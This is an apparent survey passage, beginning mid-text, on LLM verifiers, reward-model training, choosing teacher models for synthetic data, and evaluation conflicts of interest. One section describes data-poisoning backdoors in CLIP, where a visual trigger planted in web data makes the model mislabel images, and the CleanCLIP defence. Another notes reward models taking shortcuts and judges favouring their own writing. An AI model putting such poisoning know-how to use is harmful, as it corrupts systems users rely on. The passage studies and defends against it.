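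Verification helped most on hard problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30% on the top difficulty level of MATH. Self-consistency succeeds only if the right answer is the most common one. If six of ten solutions to the cable problem give $42 and two give $34, it returns $42, while a good verifier can still pick the right answer, $34.

Singhi and colleagues also worked out how best to divide a compute budget, C, between solutions and checks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew in proportion to C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution to C^0.39. With ten times the budget, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. The exponents differed for the other two models they fitted, but the number of solutions always grew faster. In most cases the verifier still needed at least 32 checks per solution to do well,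 which suggests that single checks were unreliable. Better checks would reduce the computation needed, and fine-tuning the Llama verifier did reduce it, by a factor of up to 16.

Discriminative verifiers need less compute than generative ones because they score solutions without generating text. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, found that discriminative verifiers can do poorly alone but work well when combined with self-consistency. At a fixed compute budget, the combination beat generative verification by up to 15.3% on AIME 2025. This seriously challenges GenRM-CoT as a practical method, at least on problems where one can count how many solutions share a final answer.

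Another way to reduce computation is to write out the reasoning only for difficult cases. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) describes a reward model that makes five parallel runs and uses their agreement, with a threshold of 0.8, to decide whether to reason in full. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) combines a quick numerical score and a slower written judgment in one model that can switch between them.

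### Reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers only by imitation and suggested reinforcement learning as a next step. Two of their co-authors, Hosseini and Rishabh Agarwal, worked on an early attempt to combine verifiers with reinforcement learning, *Putting the Value Back in RL* (Sareen, Moss and colleagues, 2025). Reinforcement learning on maths problems already produces many solutions labelled right or wrong. The paper's method, RL^V, reuses them to teach the same model to answer "Yes" or "No" about whether a solution is right. The objective is again a sum of two parts, but the model now learns to solve problems through reinforcement learning, while it still learns to verify through next-word prediction. The verifier does not write out its reasoning before answering, so it adds little computation.

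On 500 MATH problems with 512 solutions each, RL^V was 4% more accurate than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which judged their own solutions without being trained to do so. It also reached the same accuracy with up to 32 times less computation. The models had 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

However, the two skills did not always help each other. With one reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, giving more weight to verification raised the model's accuracy as a verifier from about 50% to 80% but cut its accuracy as a solver from about 54% to 35%. With another algorithm, a moderate weight improved both. The benefit Zhang and colleagues found from training on both tasks therefore depends on the training method. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) trains the two skills in sequence, first judging solutions and then solving problems.

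Other researchers applied reinforcement learning to the verifier itself. *RL Tango* (2025) alternately trains a solver and a verifier that writes out its reasoning, without labels for individual steps. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek extended the idea beyond maths to requests that have no single correct answer. Their 27-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-GRM, first writes principles for judging the request, then critiques each answer, and finally scores each one from 1 to 10. In training, it receives a reward of 1 if it gives its highest score to the answer marked as best in the data, and −1 if not.

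Like GenRM-CoT, DeepSeek-GRM can judge the same answers many times. Adding up 32 scores from 1 to 10 gives a scale from 32 to 320, which should reduce the ties that make coarse ratings hard to use for Best-of-n. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9% over four sets of benchmark results with one judgment and 71.0% with 32. The average rose to 72.8% when a second reward model, which outputs only a number, picked the better half of the judgments. Without the written principles, the single-judgment average fell to 67.5%.

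Written reasoning did not always give better results. Liu and colleagues also trained a purely numerical reward model from the same base model. It scored 66.7% against DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8% on questions with checkable answers, but 57.9% against 69.0% on RMB, a test of more practical requests. These results are roughly the reverse of what one would expect from *Generative Verifiers*, where writing out the reasoning helped on maths. A likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues trained their verifiers specifically to check maths, with reference solutions to learn from.

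Liu and colleagues found that when they told the model which answer was best while collecting training examples, it sometimes took a shortcut in its critique, especially on reasoning tasks. Their hint was weaker than a full reference solution, which shows where a calculation went wrong.

Creative writing has no reference solutions, so *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) has several models compare pairs of stories in both orders, and keeps a judgment as a training example only if all the models agree in both. It uses the remaining pairs, which have human labels, for reinforcement learning. The trained judge then provides the reward for training a story-writing model.

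### Correct verdicts and faulty reasons

A verifier can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, as it does in one of the published GenRM-CoT examples. In the problem, John is 28, and 20 years ago he was twice Jim's age, so Jim was 4 then and is 24 now. The solution confuses past and present ages early on and gets 44. The verifier marks the confused steps as correct, marks only the last step as wrong, and ends with the right verdict, "No". Filtering the verifier's written checks by whether their verdicts are right would keep this one.

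*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning for reward models that compare two answers. It breaks each judgment into separate reasons, matches them with reasons that people gave, and multiplies the resulting score by the reward for the verdict, so a correct verdict with no matching reasons earns nothing. The method requires human reasons, which are more expensive to collect than simple preferences.

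Mathematical proofs are harder to verify because there may be no final answer to compare. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trains a verifier to find faults in proofs and adds a second round of verification to check whether those faults are real. The second round greatly reduced the number of invented faults, and the verifier then helped train the model that writes the proofs.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*. Reinforcement learning improved their verifiers' results on proof-checking measures but did not make them more precise on problems with a final answer. They concluded that current models often reward the style or procedure of a proof rather than its validity. Judges that write out their reasoning can also be misled, and they can give a wrong score even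 when their written check is convincing.

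## How the source of the data affects training and evaluation

Developers who train a model to solve maths problems often use example solutions written by another model, usually the strongest one their computing budget allows. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, Bansal and colleagues asked whether using the same amount of computation to generate more solutions from a weaker model would work better.

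### Fewer strong solutions or more weak ones

Generating one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes a model with P parameters about 2P arithmetic operations. If a solution has W tokens and the model writes S solutions to each of n problems, the total cost is

n · S · W · 2P

Setting the cost of the weak model equal to that of the strong one, and assuming that both write solutions of similar length, leaves

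S_weak = S_strong · (P_strong / P_weak)

The team used two of Google's open models, Gemma2-27B and Gemma2-9B. The smaller model has a third of the parameters, so it can write three solutions with the compute the larger one uses for one. The team compared three solutions per problem from the smaller model with one from the larger on a low compute budget, and 30 with 10 on a high budget.

A weaker model can make up for its lower accuracy with more attempts. If the strong model has a 40% chance of solving a problem in one attempt and the weak model has a 20% chance, three independent attempts give the weak model a 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, chance of at least one correct solution.

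The researchers discarded every solution with a wrong final answer and then measured three properties of the data:

- Coverage is the share of problems with at least one correct solution.
- Diversity is the average number of different correct solutions per problem.
- The false-positive rate is the share of the remaining solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning.

At equal cost, the 9B model's data had higher coverage and diversity than the 27B model's:

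| | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | +11% | +6% | +8% | +1% |
| Diversity | +86% | +125% | +134% | +158% |

The false-positive rate was also higher, by 7% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K. The researchers checked only 50 solutions from each model by hand, so these differences amount to a few solutions at most, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's ratings of a sample of 500 showed a similar pattern.

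The team then trained three models on each dataset. Gemma-7B was a separate student that learned from one of the two larger models. Gemma2-9B learned from its own solutions or the 27B model's. Gemma2-27B learned from its own solutions or the 9B model's. Bansal and colleagues call training the 27B model on the 9B model's solutions weak-to-strong improvement. The table shows how much more accurate each model was after training on the 9B model's data instead of the 27B model's.

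| Model trained | MATH, low budget | MATH, high budget | GSM8K, low budget | GSM8K, high budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.0% | 5.8% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 3.8% | 2.0% | 1.5% | about 0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

These are relative gains, so a 5% gain would raise accuracy from 40% to 42%. They are modest, but the weaker model's data did at least as well in every case. The last row is the most surprising, because one would expect a model to learn more easily from solutions in its own style.

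The weaker model's advantage came from writing more solutions. When both models wrote one solution per problem, the weaker model's data produced worse students. Bansal and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers preferred strong models because they compared equal numbers of solutions rather than equal amounts of compute. Keeping only one correct solution per problem out of the 30 attempts also made the students worse, and making only one attempt per problem made them worse still. Diversity of solutions and coverage of problems therefore both seem to help.

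The gains were larger with two of Google's commercial models. Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.30 per million output tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $10.50, so one solution from Pro cost as much as 35 from Flash. Training on Flash's solutions improved accuracy by 31.6% for Gemma-7B, 14.4% for Gemma2-9B and 10.9% for Gemma2-27B. Even training on five solutions from Flash, which cost a seventh as much as one from Pro, gave better results. Price is only a rough measure of computation, though, because companies also consider other factors when they set it.

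The method works best when an answer key is available. Without one, more than 65% of the Gemma solutions were wrong. Filtering them with an AI judge cut this to about 25%, but the 27B model's data was then slightly better than the 9B model's. Flash's data was still better than Pro's without an answer key. Results on programming were mixed, and there were only 324 training problems. With the high budget, the 27B model's data was better for Gemma-7B and the 9B model's data was better for Gemma2-9B.

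### Learning from flawed solutions

Student models may learn the weaker model's bad reasoning along with its right answers. In one published example, the problem is to find the probability that three dice have a product of 180. The dice must show a 5 and two 6s, which can come up in three orders, so the probability is 3/216, or 1/72. In its solution, the model wrongly requires the dice to show 1, 3 and 6, whose product is 18. It then counts three orders instead of six and also gets 1/72, so the solution passes the filter.

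To test the objection, Bansal and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro check the trained models' reasoning. Models trained on the weaker model's data had false-positive rates about as low as models trained on the stronger model's data. This is reassuring, though it relies on an AI judge.

Later researchers trained models on solutions whose final answers were wrong. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), such solutions still improved student models' reasoning, often more than correct solutions written by people did. This is probably because models find it easier to imitate text written by another model, and because a solution with a wrong answer often contains many sound steps. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) sorted one small model's solutions into 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect ones. Training on only the incorrect ones gave most of the improvement in maths that training on the correct ones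 did. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that most of the reasoning in its wrong-answer solutions was sound, and that replacing them with more correct solutions made little difference to general reasoning.

Errors in training data can be harmful. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) compared training on correct solutions only with training on a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, but correct solutions alone were 4.78% better on easy problems, and the mixture was 1.66% better on hard ones.

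Bansal's later projects also found that filtering has limited benefits. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), to which Bansal was a core contributor, tested several ways of removing bad answers. For maths, checking answers with a GPT model gave an average score of 40.0%, while choosing the same number of answers at random gave 41.6%. The team decided not to filter the answers, and had the teacher model write 16 for each question.

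In their *HoneyBee* study of image reasoning, Bansal and colleagues found that removing solutions with wrong answers helped by about a point with two of six question sources and slightly hurt with the other four. The filter also left less training data, so these results may understate the value of correct solutions. The team still filtered the final dataset. For newly invented questions, which had no answer key, they generated four solutions per question. If at least three gave the same answer, they kept those solutions.

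### Choosing a teacher

Guha and colleagues also compared teachers directly. Each one wrote 31,600 training examples for the same student, which had 7 billion parameters. With maths questions, the students' average scores over eight tests were:

| Teacher | Student's average score |
|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 44.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.6% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 30.6% |

QwQ-32B was the better teacher, even though DeepSeek-R1 is the stronger model on several of these tests and beats it by 23% on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. In *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, the weaker model was the better teacher only because it wrote more solutions. QwQ-32B did so with the same number of examples, so its solutions must have been easier to learn from or more useful in some other way.

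*HoneyBee* used only one teacher, Meta's Llama-4-Scout, but its students improved as the number of solutions per question grew, which fits the earlier finding about diversity. Bansal and colleagues also trained Llama-4-Scout on 50,000 examples from the dataset it had helped to create, and its average score on seven tests rose from 59.3% to 61.5%. A model can therefore learn from its own solutions, at least after a filter has removed many of the bad ones.

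Other researchers had already questioned the preference for strong teachers. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, tested twenty teachers with five students and found that larger models often did not teach smaller ones better. They argued that the teacher must suit the student. Several later papers support this:

- For *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), researchers paired many teachers and students and found no simple rule based on size or model family. Very strong teachers often did badly with very weak students, but a 4-billion-parameter teacher was also ineffective with a 14-billion-parameter student. This suggests that weak-to-strong improvement does not always work.
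- *Beyond Imitation* (2026) introduces a test of whether a solution suits a student. The student sees part of a correct solution and tries to finish it, and its success rate shows how well it can use the teacher's intermediate steps.
- *In Good GRACEs* (2025) describes a score for choosing a teacher, based on how diverse its data is and how well it matches the student. Teachers chosen this way improved students' results by 7% on GSM8K and 2% on MATH, compared with using the teacher that performed best itself.
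- In *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026), a cheaper data generator from the student's own model family worked better than stronger models, and reduced the computation for generating data by 63% to 77%.

A stronger teacher still helps on some tasks. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) studies models that write proofs of program correctness. The student solved 39% of the test problems within 100 attempts when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the teacher, compared with 15% when the teacher was the lighter o4-mini. A weak teacher that rarely finds a valid proof may provide little useful training data, even if it makes many attempts.

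### Repairing poisoned image-text models

Training data can also contain errors that someone added on purpose. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions.

CLIP turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, called a representation. Contrastive training makes the representations of an image and its own caption more similar, and those of mismatched pairs less similar. If s(j, k) is the similarity between image j and caption k, the loss for image j is

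−log [e^(s(j, j)/τ) / Σₖ e^(s(j, k)/τ)]

where the sum runs over all the captions in the batch and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Suppose there are two captions, τ is 0.2, and the image has a similarity of 0.8 to its own caption and 0.2 to the other. The loss is about 0.05. If the similarities are the other way round, it is about 3.05. CLIP applies the same loss to captions, comparing each with all the images.

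The trained model can label an image without further training. It compares the image with captions such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest one.

Developers collect CLIP's training pairs from the web, where an attacker may be able to alter some of them. The attacker adds a trigger, a particular visual pattern, to some images and gives them captions that name the wrong object. Altering a tiny fraction of the training data is enough for contrastive training to link the pattern to that object. The finished model then labels any image with the trigger as, say, a banana, but its accuracy on ordinary images barely changes, so users are unlikely to notice.

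Bansal and colleagues repaired poisoned models by training them further on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs. They kept the contrastive loss and added one that works within each modality, meaning within images and within text. It makes an image's representation similar to that of an altered copy of the same image, and different from those of other images. It does the same for captions and reworded copies. The full loss is

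L = λ₁ · L_contrastive + λ₂ · L_within

with both weights normally set to 1. The table gives averages over four types of attack. Attack success is the share of images with the trigger that the model labels as the attacker intended.

| Further training | Attack success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Contrastive loss only | 91.7% | 18.2% |
| Within-modality loss only | 0.6% | 12.6% |
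| Both losses (CleanCLIP) | 7.9% | 18.5% |

Contrastive training on clean data does little to remove the false link, probably because no clean image contains the trigger and so nothing contradicts the link. The within-modality loss weakens the false link by making the model represent images by their own content, independently of their captions. Used alone, it also weakens the true links between images and captions, which the contrastive loss preserves.

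The representations changed as this explanation predicts. Adding a trigger to an image moved its representation by an average distance of 0.4 in an unpoisoned model, 1.62 in a poisoned model, and 0.57 in the poisoned model after the repair.

Ordinary accuracy was low throughout because the team trained these models on only 3 million pairs. They also poisoned a public CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs, then repaired it. The repair reduced attack success from 94.6% to 17% and accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

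The defence has several weaknesses. With only 10,000 clean pairs, average attack success was 21.7%, and one type of attack still worked 53% of the time. When the poisoned share of the original data was six times higher, attack success after the repair was 24.7%, though giving the within-modality loss more weight reduced this to 14%. Clean pairs from a different dataset also removed most of the effect, but they lowered accuracy from about 19% to 15%. Adding the within-modality loss during the original training on poisoned data failed against three of the four attacks, so the defence depends on having data that the user knows is clean.

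Users who have labelled images for a specific task can do better. Training the image half of the model on 50,000 labelled images reduced attack success to almost zero, with accuracy of about 41%. Training on 5,000 also removed the trigger's effect, but accuracy was only about 12%.

### Private evaluation by data vendors

The companies that supply training data may also test the models trained on it. Bansal and Maini (2025) argue in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that this makes the tests less trustworthy. Pratyush Maini was at Carnegie Mellon University and DatologyAI, a company that curates training data.

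Developers train models on much of the web, including the exams and contests from which researchers build public tests. A model may score well because its training data included the questions, which is a good reason to keep tests private. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) describes how researchers can also leak questions by testing a company's model, because the company can then use the questions they send for training. A private evaluator can write new questions, keep them secret and hire experts to judge the answers. But it still has to send the questions to the models, so it also depends on what the developers do with them.

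Bansal and Maini's main example is Scale AI, which sells training data and runs private leaderboards called SEAL. Its customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it also ranks. Such a company has a financial reason to design tests that suit its clients, and outsiders can't inspect the questions to check whether it has. Smaller developers that don't buy its data could be at a disadvantage.

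Even if the company acts in good faith, annotators who write the training answers and later judge the models may prefer answers that resemble their own. This bias is similar to the evaluation inconsistency between ratings and rankings, except that here training and evaluation share the annotators' taste.

To measure the effect, Bansal and Maini used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of two companies' annotators. Each model answered 10,000 instructions. The researchers trained one copy of Mistral-7B on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's. Both copies then responded to 805 new instructions, and GPT-4o and Claude judged the responses.

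| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) |
| Claude | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) |

Claude and GPT-4o each favoured the model trained on its own answers more than the other judge did, and the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Claude's judgments put the model trained on Claude's answers 81 Elo points ahead of the one trained on GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o's judgments put the two within 7 points of each other.

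The size of each judge's bias is less clear. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes (407 − 314 and 489 − 396). GPT-4o was almost neutral between the two students. Perhaps only Claude was biased, or perhaps Claude's student was better and GPT-4o's bias hid this. A third judge that had trained neither student could have helped distinguish between these explanations.

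The experiment also gives little indication of how strong the effect would be with human annotators. Each AI model wrote all of one student's training data and then acted as the only judge, while a data company employs many annotators with different tastes. Bansal and Maini point out that language models also tend to recognise and favour their own writing. They add that they do not see the effect in the SEAL rankings of the time, so their paper is a warning about incentives and not evidence that a particular leaderboard is biased.

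They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties to developers, and suggest barriers between divisions like those that financial firms use to prevent conflicts of interest. Ideally, the organisations that test models would be separate from those that help train them. Disclosure would tell readers about a conflict but would not change the annotators' tastes. Hiring different people to write training data and to judge models would address that problem more directly, if the two groups followed different guidelines about what makes a good answer.
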